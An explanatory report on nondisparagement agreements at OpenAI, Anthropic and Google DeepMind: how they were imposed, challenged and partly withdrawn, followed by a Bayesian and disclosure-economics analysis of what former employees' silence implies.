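Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He says he had urged Altman to put more time and resources into safety, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. When Kokotajlo left, he understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he didn't sign the departure agreement. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI mattered more. He told the company he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his decision.

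TIME puts the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value, but guessed that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He later explained that this total included the equity, so the family kept $15 for every $85 he gave up. If both figures are right, the family had about $2.35 million with the equity and $350,000 without it.

Kokotajlo expected to lose his shares just for keeping the option to speak, whereas the researcher in the earlier decision rule had a small chance of losing hers if she spoke. He also had to decide before he knew how he would use that option. Soon after leaving, he wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

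Few people would pay that much to keep the option of criticizing OpenAI later. Suppose a departing researcher thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she'll ever have a criticism of OpenAI that she would pay $500,000 to be able to publish. Her freedom to publish it is worth about $100,000 to her when she leaves, so she signs rather than give up $2 million. If OpenAI does something she considers reckless three years later, she has already promised not to say so. The agreements could therefore suppress criticism of things that OpenAI hadn't yet done when people signed them.

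Some of Kokotajlo's readers asked whether he would have done more good by signing and giving the money away. One reply was that a secret nondisparagement agreement should disqualify people from leading roles in AI safety and policy, so by refusing he had also protected his future work. Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether refusing was worth it. He seems to have kept the equity, because OpenAI announced in May that it hadn't cancelled anyone's vested units and never would. Because he hadn't signed, he was also free to reveal that the agreement existed.

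The confidentiality agreement Daniel Kokotajlo signed when he joined OpenAI stayed in force after he left. He could write that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people), but he couldn't support this with what he had seen in internal documents. In June 2024 he joined other current and former lab staff in an open letter asking for more freedom to raise such concerns.

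OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, by his account just before his vesting cliff. He says the company offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit documents, and he turned it down. He would have received equity he hadn't yet earned in exchange for signing, whereas Kokotajlo would only have kept equity he already owned.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

After Piper's first report appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change in policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

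The next day, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff in a message that the provision had been there since 2019. He said his team had noticed it about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay.

The documents in the second report cast doubt on these accounts. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the company's head of personnel, had both signed a separation letter under which people with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units." Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement and was still signing papers with such terms on 29 April, around or shortly after the time Kwon's team supposedly noticed the problem. All three signatures on the signature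 page of the incorporation papers were Altman's.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into those papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but didn't answer the question.

Chief executives sign many legal documents without reading them closely, so Altman may not have known. It is much harder to believe that nobody senior did. OpenAI's staff were repeating the threat to people who hesitated, and when one of them resisted, somebody made a new threat. Vox couldn't establish who had authorised it. Whether Altman knew matters for whether to trust him, but it hardly affects whether the threat worked, because a departing researcher who got that email had to take it seriously either way.

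### The release of former staff

On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. The company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed the agreement. It also promised not to enforce nondisparagement terms or nonsolicitation terms, which typically stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. OpenAI said it would also remove nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers.

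The retreat was real but incomplete. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. It didn't release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Piper believed that this exception covered Sutskever and probably some of the people who had left to lead Anthropic. If she was right, it applied to only a few people, but they included some whose opinions of OpenAI the public would most like to hear. A mutual agreement is fairer to the person who signs it, because they get a promise in return, but it doesn't benefit the public.

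The legal force of the release was also uncertain. Under the original agreement, only a document signed by both sides could change its terms, and OpenAI had only sent an email. OpenAI told some people that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. It released others from the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms only, which on a strict reading left the secrecy term in place. One former employee noticed that announcing the release would reveal the agreement, so they asked OpenAI for permission to talk about it and got it. Few others announced publicly that OpenAI had released them.

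OpenAI also didn't clearly give up its power over tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company didn't expect this to change, without promising that it wouldn't. This might reassure someone who had moved to a rival, but less so someone who planned to criticise OpenAI. Piper wanted OpenAI to commit to not excluding anyone for criticising it or refusing to sign a document. The later sales did include former employees in general, but a critic in May 2024 couldn't have known that they would.

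### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' letters

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. Under SEC rules, companies may not stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to SEC rewards for such reports and had required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure paperwork. The SEC generally investigates in private, so it can drop a complaint without the public finding out.

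Later that month, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman whether OpenAI would commit to not enforcing its nondisparagement agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to him, asking for evidence that the company had changed its practices. Altman replied in a social media post on 1 August that OpenAI had "voided" the nondisparagement terms in May, along with its right to cancel vested equity. "Voided" is stronger than the memo's promise not to enforce the terms, and OpenAI would have trouble explaining the statement away if it later sued a critic. But the post still gives former employees much weaker protection than a signed release would.

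### How much criticism the agreements prevented

The documents prove that OpenAI had a way to silence former staff and threatened to use it. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would otherwise have spoken, or what they would have said. If 300 people signed, for example, the paperwork would look the same whether the agreements silenced three critics or 100.

The agreements could suppress a narrower range of statements than the phrase "lifelong gag" suggests. Former employees could still give general estimates of AI risk, and their confidentiality agreements already stopped them from revealing internal test results. The nondisparagement term mainly added a ban on using public facts or general impressions to criticise OpenAI's conduct. Losing that criticism could still be serious. A statement such as "I worked there for three years and I don't trust the people in charge" reveals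 no secret, but many readers would give it more weight than a long technical paper.

The agreements also didn't apply to everyone who left OpenAI, or stop everyone they did apply to from criticising the company. Hubinger, who worked at OpenAI for a time before joining Anthropic, wasn't subject to one. Leike first announced his departure in May 2024 with the words "I resigned", but within days, before the company had released anyone from the agreements, he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It isn't clear whether he had signed. Someone who had just left could have criticised the company first and decided later whether to sign, though this would have put a lot of money at risk.

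Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, signed the release when she left OpenAI. She recalled thinking that nobody could seriously mean it to cover true or reasonable criticism. She doesn't remember the financial penalties affecting her decisions, and she was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. In 2023 she sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and hadn't let her donate the equity or give it to a colleague.

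Barnes thought that signing had probably affected her to some extent. She wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information. For an evaluator, that is a strong reason to honour even a contract she considered absurd, and it would have been just as strong without any equity involved.

She also wrote that she and many other researchers had felt able to share honest criticism of labs only with a few people they trusted. In her experience, one of the main reasons was confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person observed inside the company. Another was the labs' informal power. A lab that dislikes a critic can lose interest in working with them, apply its confidentiality rules to them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. She added that many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts rather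 than campaigners.

Hilton made a similar argument about former OpenAI staff who had moved into government or model evaluation. People in those jobs already avoid criticizing particular companies so as not to seem partisan, so he thought a non-disparagement agreement would make less difference to them. He would have been surprised if many of them felt constrained in their official duties. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had until recently been subject to an agreement himself. A critic replied that outsiders couldn't check whether these people felt constrained, since someone holding back looks the same as someone with no complaints.

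In principle, someone could check whether the nondisparagement agreement led a particular official who used to work at OpenAI to leave damaging information out of a bland public assessment of the company, even though the information was already public or otherwise not confidential. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, but the secrecy term would have made one very hard to find before May 2024.

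Barnes's testimony deserves a lot of weight because she had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that researchers hold back criticism. Her view that money didn't affect her is less certain. People are bad at noticing such influences on themselves, as Moore and colleagues' experiment showed. She had also sold her equity before she wrote this, and someone who still held $2 million in OpenAI units might have felt differently. The people willing to discuss the agreement publicly were probably those who were least afraid of it.

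If Barnes is right about the main restraints, OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 solved the smaller part of the problem. Former staff could now say they distrusted the company, but most still couldn't reveal what they had seen there, and people who worked with labs still had reasons to stay on good terms with them.

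## Nondisparagement terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked staff to promise not to criticise them. Anthropic put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements, and Google DeepMind put one in the contracts of at least some of its British staff. No evidence has emerged that either company threatened to take back vested equity. Both later said they wouldn't enforce the terms in some circumstances, which is a weaker commitment than deleting them.

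### Anthropic's severance agreements

On 30 June 2024, about five weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from nondisparagement terms, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that Anthropic had used similar terms. He was confident that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He said he had this from private information and wouldn't estimate how many people had signed. He didn't know of Anthropic withholding vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as at OpenAI.

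Some current and former employees replied that they had not signed a nondisparagement agreement. One current employee had reread their contract a few days earlier and found no such term. Another commenter pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their agreement until they left. Someone who left Anthropic in June 2023 said they had neither signed nor been offered such an agreement. This is better evidence, because it means Anthropic can't have been asking everyone who left to sign one.

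A few days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the pattern. He wrote that the company had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Severance usually goes to people who were dismissed or whose jobs were cut. People who resign often get none, so they would have had no severance agreement to sign. McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. That was a month before Habryka's post and two weeks after the OpenAI story broke.

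McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind, replied that his own agreement had clearly barred him from disclosing that it existed. He asked whether Anthropic still planned to enforce the terms on subjects other than safety. Anthropic then released him from the whole agreement, but it isn't clear whether it did the same for everyone else.

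Severance is a fairer bargaining tool than vested equity, because someone who refuses to sign loses an extra payment but keeps everything she has already earned. It may still be almost as effective at getting people to sign. A researcher who has just lost her salary could find $100,000 very hard to turn down, especially if she has no particular criticism in mind.

One participant in the discussion defended such deals, arguing that a company with good reasons for firing someone may reasonably pay them not to complain in public that the firing was unfair. But the participant added that a much narrower contract would be enough. It could cover only complaints about the dismissal, let signers say that they had signed, and leave them free to criticise the company years later over something it did in public. Anthropic's terms seem to have been broader. They would also have applied to anyone dismissed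 after an argument about safety, whose account the public would particularly want to hear.

In October 2024 Anthropic put its assurance into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of its models. It promised not to impose nondisparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It could still use nondisparagement terms that excluded safety concerns, but signers could reveal that the terms existed. Coxon's public attack on Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026 fits that policy, though he might have spoken out without it.

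How much an exception for safety concerns protects former employees depends on what counts as a safety concern. The exception clearly covers someone who says that Anthropic ignored a dangerous test result, but someone who says that its leaders can't be trusted, or that it shouldn't work with the military, might have to argue that this is a safety concern. Anthropic can also change the policy by itself, whereas it couldn't take back a signed release.

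### The clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori was a research engineer in London who worked on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her last day at Google DeepMind was 20 October 2026, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day, the BBC published an interview in which she said she had resigned because Google was doing more and more work for the US and Israeli armed forces. She also said her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google "for the duration of my life".

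On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted the clause, which came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch said the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He says he complained about it through a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed.

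Liguori's interview prompted other UK staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Many had signed it as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reports that The Washington Post saw one of these contracts, which still bound the employee after they left and set no end date. Dozens of people discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984", after George Orwell's novel.

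Many of them had to look, which suggests they had not been thinking about the clause. It can't have been stopping people who didn't know about it from speaking. The publicity may even have made things worse for them for a while, because they now knew they had promised to keep quiet.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. By 3 November a spokesperson had said that Google had "recently" removed the post-employment part of the ban from its terms for new hires. That wording leaves open whether Google was responding to the protest or had already planned the change. Google didn't say whether it would amend existing contracts, as the staff who spoke to the Post wanted, and no such change had been reported by mid-November.

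Google's general reply was that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility. It also told the BBC that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. But IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Liguori as saying, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that another former DeepMind engineer is suing Google, claiming that it dismissed them for objecting internally to its sales to the Israeli military.

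Employees can use Google's channels to report a problem to a senior leader, but even if those channels work well, they don't inform the public. One employee who spoke to the Post was worried about the public. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes the employee's view that the public often learns about harms from AI only when staff speak out.

### Criticism of military work

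Neither resignation was mainly about AI escaping human control. Liguori told Democracy Now! that the danger lay in people's decisions to put AI into military systems without firm limits. She thought that talk of rogue models excused company leaders from responsibility, according to HR NEWS. Kirsch's objections overlapped more with safety researchers' concerns. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified uses and for developing superintelligence safely, as Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială* reports.

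The clause therefore applied to much more than warnings of catastrophe. An exception like Anthropic's would probably have covered Kirsch's remark about superintelligence, but it is less clear whether it would have covered Liguori's shame at working for a military supplier. As Kirsch describes it, the clause also seems to restrict some claims about particular models, since a former employee who called a Google model unsafe would be criticising the company's product. Like OpenAI's agreement, it would not restrict general estimates of risk.

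The clause didn't stop either of them. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who left DeepMind in June, also spoke out. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he wrote in a July blog post that senior management had insisted Google wouldn't sign a classified deal with the Pentagon, and that he couldn't stay in good conscience once it had. It isn't known whether his contract had the same clause. But all three had given up their jobs over a matter of conscience, and such a clause is least likely to deter people willing to do that.

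### Why a clause can deter if nobody will enforce it

One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Company lawyers may instead have copied standard terms from one contract to the next without much thought, and McCandlish said something similar about Anthropic's terms. A signer can't tell from the contract which explanation is right.

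British law voids a nondisparagement clause where it would stop a protected disclosure, but the signer has to work out whether what she wants to say qualifies. Evidence that a model endangers people might well qualify, while a general opinion that the company has lost its principles might not. She may need legal advice, and even that may not settle the question.

If a former engineer thinks there is a one-in-200 chance that Google would sue her over a critical comment, and that defending herself would cost £100,000, her expected cost is £500. Someone who has just resigned in protest would readily accept that risk. But confirming a detail for a journalist, or adding a frank sentence to a podcast interview, is rarely worth £500 to the person who does it. A weak threat like this mostly deters small and moderate criticisms, while people who are angry enough ignore it, so the public may get the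 impression that former staff are either furious or content.

Google's promise of 30 October should lower that one-in-200 estimate a lot, because suing a critic after making it would be embarrassing and legally awkward. The estimate stays above zero because an executive made the promise in an internal discussion, and later managers might disagree with it. A court might well enforce the promise, but the engineer would find that out only after Google had sued her. Spider's Web also distinguishes between promising not to use a clause and striking it out of a signed contract.

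If Google never intends to enforce the clause, deleting it would take little more than paperwork. The company may simply not have done it yet, since only a few weeks had passed. It may also want to keep the clause for an extreme case, such as a former executive who campaigns against the company on behalf of a rival. A written release with a narrow exception could cover such a case.

Some people would keep quiet even if they were certain that Google would never sue. They gave their word, and they may want future employers to see that they keep it, as Barnes did after she left OpenAI. A formal release would free them to speak, but a promise not to enforce the agreement might not, because they would still technically be breaking the agreement each time they spoke.

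The promise also covers only people who leave DeepMind, and the new terms lift only the ban on criticism after employment. Current staff and new hires can still get into trouble for criticising Google in public. The two employees who spoke to the Post did so anonymously because they feared the company would retaliate.

### The companies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
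| Who signed | Most people who left | Some people who took severance, and some staff outside the US | At least some UK staff |
| When | On leaving | On leaving, or as part of a non-US job contract | As part of the job contract or a related agreement |
| How long it lasted | For life | Not public | For life |
| Secret | Yes | Yes, in at least one case | No secrecy term reported |
| Vested equity at risk | Yes | No, according to the company | No threat reported |
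| What the company did | Dropped the terms and released most signers by email | Began removing the terms and promised not to enforce them over safety concerns | Promised not to enforce the clause against leavers and shortened the ban for new hires |

OpenAI's terms were the harshest, because they combined a lifelong ban with secrecy and the threat of losing a fortune. DeepMind's were arguably worse in one respect, because new recruits gave up the right to criticise Google before they had seen anything to criticise, and probably without giving the clause much thought. People leaving OpenAI at least knew the company when they decided whether to sign, and might already have had a criticism in mind. However, a recruit who refused DeepMind's terms would only have lost a job offer, and Google's shares trade on the open market, so the company has no tender offers from which to exclude a critic.

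No comparable clause from an AI researcher's contract at Meta or xAI seems to have become public. That is weak evidence that the companies don't use such clauses, since Anthropic's terms stayed hidden until someone passed on private information, and DeepMind's went largely unnoticed until two people resigned.

Meta has shown that it will enforce a nondisparagement term. In March 2025 it took Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy executive at Facebook, to arbitration over a memoir that criticized the company. The arbitrator temporarily ordered her to stop promoting the book because of a nondisparagement promise in her severance agreement. She wasn't an AI researcher and the book wasn't mainly about AI, but a Meta researcher who has signed a similar agreement has good reason to take its terms seriously.

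## What can be inferred from an employee's silence

Most people who leave an AI lab never criticise it in public. Some observers conclude that these former employees have nothing to complain about, while others point to agreements that restrict what they can say and suspect that they are hiding something. Which conclusion is better depends on how likely each person would have been to speak if she had a complaint.

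### Bayes' rule and a silent former employee

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much an observation should change an estimate. Let C mean that a former employee has a serious criticism of her lab, and S that she has stayed silent. Then

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the observer's prior estimate of the chance that the employee has a serious criticism. P(S | C) is the chance that someone with such a criticism would stay silent, and P(C | S) is the estimate he should have after taking her silence into account.

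Suppose 1,000 people have left a lab, all of them are free to speak, and half have a serious criticism of it. Most people don't attack a former employer, so say 70 percent of those with a serious criticism stay silent, as do 95 percent of those without one. That makes 350 silent people with a criticism and 475 without, so the chance that a silent person has one is 350 in 825, or about 42 percent. This is lower than the 50 percent for the whole group, so a former employee's silence is mildly reassuring.

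Now suppose all 1,000 have signed a nondisparagement agreement, and the shares who stay silent rise to 98 and 99 percent. Almost everyone is silent whatever they think, so the estimate barely moves from 50 percent. An observer who doesn't know who signed, but thinks it 60 percent likely that any given person did, should end up in between:

| Former staff | Silent, with a criticism | Silent, without one | Chance that a silent person has one |
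|---|---|---|---|
| All free to speak | 350 | 475 | 42% |
| All bound by an agreement | 490 | 495 | 50% |
| 60% bound, 40% free | 434 | 487 | 47% |

These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. If an agreement silences nearly everyone, silence is uninformative and an observer should return to his prior. Someone who had found the silence of former OpenAI staff reassuring should have raised his estimate from 42 percent back to about 50, but not to 80, when he learned of the agreements in May 2024.

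The estimated chance that a silent former employee has a criticism can rise above the prior if the lab is more likely to ask critics to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Suppose half of departing employees are critics, the lab asks 80 percent of them and 40 percent of the others to sign, and everyone asked agrees. Two-thirds of the signers are then critics, and their silence hardly changes that estimate. Anthropic's severance agreements could have had a weak version of this effect, since some of the people who took severance may have left after an argument. OpenAI asked most people who left, so being asked said very little about whether someone had a criticism. Signing might even have been slight evidence against a serious criticism, since people with one had more reason to refuse, as Kokotajlo did.

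Silence from a whole group can be much stronger evidence than silence from one person. Suppose the estimated chance that a team saw something seriously wrong is 50 percent, and ten former members who are free to speak say nothing. If they decide independently, applying the same percentages lowers the estimate to about 5 percent. If all ten are under an agreement, it falls only to about 47 percent. But former colleagues don't decide independently. Each may be waiting for someone else to go first, and one upcoming tender offer could keep all ten quiet, so their silence deserves much less weight than the calculation implies.

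### When silence should look bad

Two 1981 economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argue in essence that silence should look suspicious. Milgrom imagined a salesman who can report or hide each fact about his product but can't lie. A sensible buyer assumes that any hidden fact is bad, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding it and ends up revealing everything.

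Smith explains the steps with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, lecture notes from Stanford. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 show theirs to employers. The other students average 2.9, so employers assume 2.9 for anyone who shows nothing. Students with more than 2.9 then do better by showing their grades. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those with more than 2.45 show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by showing it.

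A student's silence about grades is a bad sign because employers expect students with good grades to mention them. The earlier example differs because the observer was listening for criticism of the lab, so silence from someone free to speak was reassuring.

Some statements help the former lab staff who can truthfully make them. Suppose an official used to work at OpenAI and now tests AI models for a government. She wants the public to trust her judgement of OpenAI's models, so it helps her to say, "I am free to criticise OpenAI." If everyone who could truthfully say this did so, the public could conclude that those who stayed silent were still bound not to criticise the company.

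The argument applies even more strongly to the lab, because a lab can clearly talk about its own contracts. It could publish a signed release covering all its former staff. If it says it has released them but won't publish such a release, people have more reason to suspect the lab than to suspect any one silent employee.

### When outsiders can't tell who is able to speak

Unravelling depends on the strong assumption, as Milgrom pointed out, that the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the company's earnings. In one of his explanations, which Smith sets out, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to release, so managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news. The same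 reasoning applies to someone who has information but no credible way to convey it.

In the grades example, suppose half the students have lost their transcripts and can't prove it. By Smith's formula, students who still have theirs hide any average below about 2.83, and employers should assume an average of 2.83 for everyone who shows nothing. Even if only one student in ten has lost a transcript, students with averages below about 2.48 can still hide them. A small number of people who can't speak therefore makes it possible for many others to hide what they know.

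Secret agreements make silence harder to interpret. A former OpenAI employee who had signed a non-disparagement agreement couldn't say so, and outsiders couldn't distinguish her from someone who had never signed and didn't care to comment. If OpenAI had made its agreements public, observers would at least have known whose silence to disregard as evidence.

Silence about a particular model can also be ambiguous. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. When he knows that the product is bad, he stays silent, and buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has no clear result to report. Similarly, a lab that publishes nothing about a dangerous ability might have found it, found nothing, or run a test that didn't work.

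Unravelling can also fail when everyone is known to be able to speak, because speaking has drawbacks. In Smith's version of the model, if showing a transcript is as bad for a student as losing 0.2 grade points, everyone below 2.4 keeps quiet. A former employee might face a week of calls from journalists or an awkward conversation with friends at the lab. In an example from the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), which covers corporate law, politicians sometimes withhold their tax returns even though doing so makes voters suspicious.

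People also aren't as suspicious as the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran an experiment with 324 people in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or said nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it. About 95 percent of players with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 said nothing, and they earned more that way because the second players guessed too high.

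Players learned to be suspicious enough of silence when they swapped roles and found out the true number after every round. Statistics on how often people had revealed each number weren't enough. Nobody gets such regular feedback on why former lab staff stay silent. The public found out only once, in May 2024, why so many former OpenAI staff had been quiet.

### The list of former OpenAI staff

About a week after OpenAI began releasing people from their non-disparagement agreements, the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* was an attempt to work out who was still bound. It gave a partial list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them.

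The title refers to warrant canaries. US intelligence agencies can order a company to hand over customers' data and forbid it from revealing the order. Some companies therefore posted a statement that they had never received such an order, and could take the statement down if one arrived. The LessWrong post asked former employees who were free of OpenAI's terms to say so in a comment or by email, so that readers would learn more about who might not be free.

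The post's greatest concern was people who had gone on to work in AI policy or model evaluation. Its examples included the chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute, the head of safety at the institute's American counterpart and the head of governance at Apollo. The post argued that the public could hardly trust them to judge OpenAI if they had promised never to criticise it.

The list changed as people replied. Geoffrey Irving, then research director at the UK institute, said he had never signed. The policy head of METR and the director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said the same. Barnes reported that OpenAI had released her. A footnote eventually included seven people who had publicly said that the terms didn't apply to them, among them Kokotajlo and Hubinger. On 1 June, a note was added to the post saying that Hilton disputed its broad reading of one clause and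 that he might be right.

These corrections show that being on the list proved little. Four corrections left five of the nine senior people as examples, and at least three of the nine had never signed. The true share who hadn't signed could be lower, because people who were free had more reason to reply, or higher, because some of those who didn't reply may also have been free.

The number of announcements was even weaker evidence of how many people were still bound. Suppose OpenAI had released 450 of the 500 people and only five announced it. Of the 495 who said nothing, 50, or about 10 percent, would still be bound, so silence would be almost no evidence that a person was bound. If OpenAI had released only 50 people and five announced it, 450 of the 495 silent people, or about 91 percent, would still be bound. Five announcements are compatible with both cases, and choosing between them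 requires knowing how often a released person would announce it.

One commenter objected that canaries might work less well against private companies than against governments. American law makes it hard for the government to force anyone to speak, but a private contract might be able to require a statement, perhaps even a false one. The commenter still found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie. Another commenter replied that the proposal didn't need statements prepared in advance. If Bob and Joe say that OpenAI has released them and Alice doesn't, her silence stands out more.

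Silence suggests that someone is still bound only if released people usually speak up. If 60 percent of the 450 released people had announced their release, a silent person would have had about a 22 percent chance of still being bound. That is more than double the original 10 percent, but still a poor basis for accusing Alice of anything.

### Why so few people announced their release

Participants in the discussion disagreed about what the silence meant. One doubted that OpenAI had released most people from their promises not to criticise it, because so few had confirmed being released. This commenter was especially surprised by the silence of people in policy and evaluation jobs. An active promise seemed to the commenter to disqualify someone from most such jobs, so anyone free of one should have wanted to make that clear.

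Hilton, whom OpenAI had released, offered several more ordinary explanations. Some may have worried about remaining legal uncertainty or other ways the company could retaliate. Others were taking their time to decide what to say or didn't want to be associated with a controversy. Most didn't want to attack their old employer anyway, so their release may not have seemed worth mentioning.

Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the announcement later told her they had been released, as did many others. Setting aside the exception for mutual agreements, she had heard from nobody OpenAI had left out, and she thought such a person would probably have contacted her anonymously. People who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably get an email, but those she knew of could get a release by asking. She wasn't surprised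 that most people made no public comment.

Piper's evidence is good that OpenAI released most of its former staff. If it had left out half of them at random, the chance that all six people would have been released is one in 64. But if it had left out one in ten, the chance would be better than even. The sceptical commenter mainly feared that OpenAI had left out a few important people, and the release of six ordinary former employees is very weak evidence against that. Piper guessed that the officials on the list were free too, if they had ever signed, but she didn't claim to know.

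People who gain the right to speak may not use it quickly. When OpenAI announced the releases, one observer reasonably predicted online that either most of the company's likely critics would soon say they were free to speak, or the company was misleading people. Few said so, yet Piper's enquiries suggest that the company had done most of what it promised.

Fear probably explains some of the silence. The secrecy term explains some too, since at least one released employee asked OpenAI's permission before mentioning his release. But Hilton's explanations don't depend on a threat, and they fit how people usually treat former employers. In 2024, some people blamed the agreements for how little Anthropic's founders had said about leaving OpenAI, but founders of a rival company also have a commercial reason to avoid a public quarrel.

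### Criticism of a lab and views about AI risk

The number in the earlier example was the chance that someone had a serious criticism of her lab, which is different from the chance that she thought AI was dangerous. A researcher may think her former lab is honest and well run and still put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, or she may think the risk is tiny and that the chief executive is a liar. If half of OpenAI's silent former staff had a serious criticism, some of those criticisms would be about pay, office politics or products.

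A signer can still give a general estimate of risk, so her silence on that subject is evidence of what she thinks, but it is weak evidence because few researchers publish an estimate at all. If 90 percent of worried researchers and 95 percent of unworried ones never give an estimate, silence lowers the probability that a researcher is worried only from 50 percent to about 49. Surveys and colleagues' beliefs are better evidence of what a silent researcher thinks about general risk.

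Confidentiality agreements limit what can be inferred from silence about a particular model. Before a lab releases a model, its staff's silence reveals almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous. Once the model is public, anyone can test it and staff can discuss the results. If an insider then ignores a serious flaw that everyone else is discussing, her silence is a little more informative, though she may know something confidential and prefer to avoid the whole subject.

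### Farewell letters and praise

People who leave a lab often publish a short message thanking their colleagues without giving a reason for going. Readers sometimes look for hidden warnings in these messages, but curt and warm ones can be equally hard to interpret. Leike's first announcement in May 2024 was two words long, and he criticized OpenAI within days, so readers who took its coldness as a bad sign were right. But people remember that case because of the criticism that followed, and they forget the short messages that were not followed by any.

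Sutskever left OpenAI the same week. He wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under leaders including Altman. In October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a long memo he had sent to board members in autumn 2023, in which he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever may have changed his mind before he left, since he had publicly regretted his part in removing Altman. Even so, his farewell gave no sign that he had ever held such a view.

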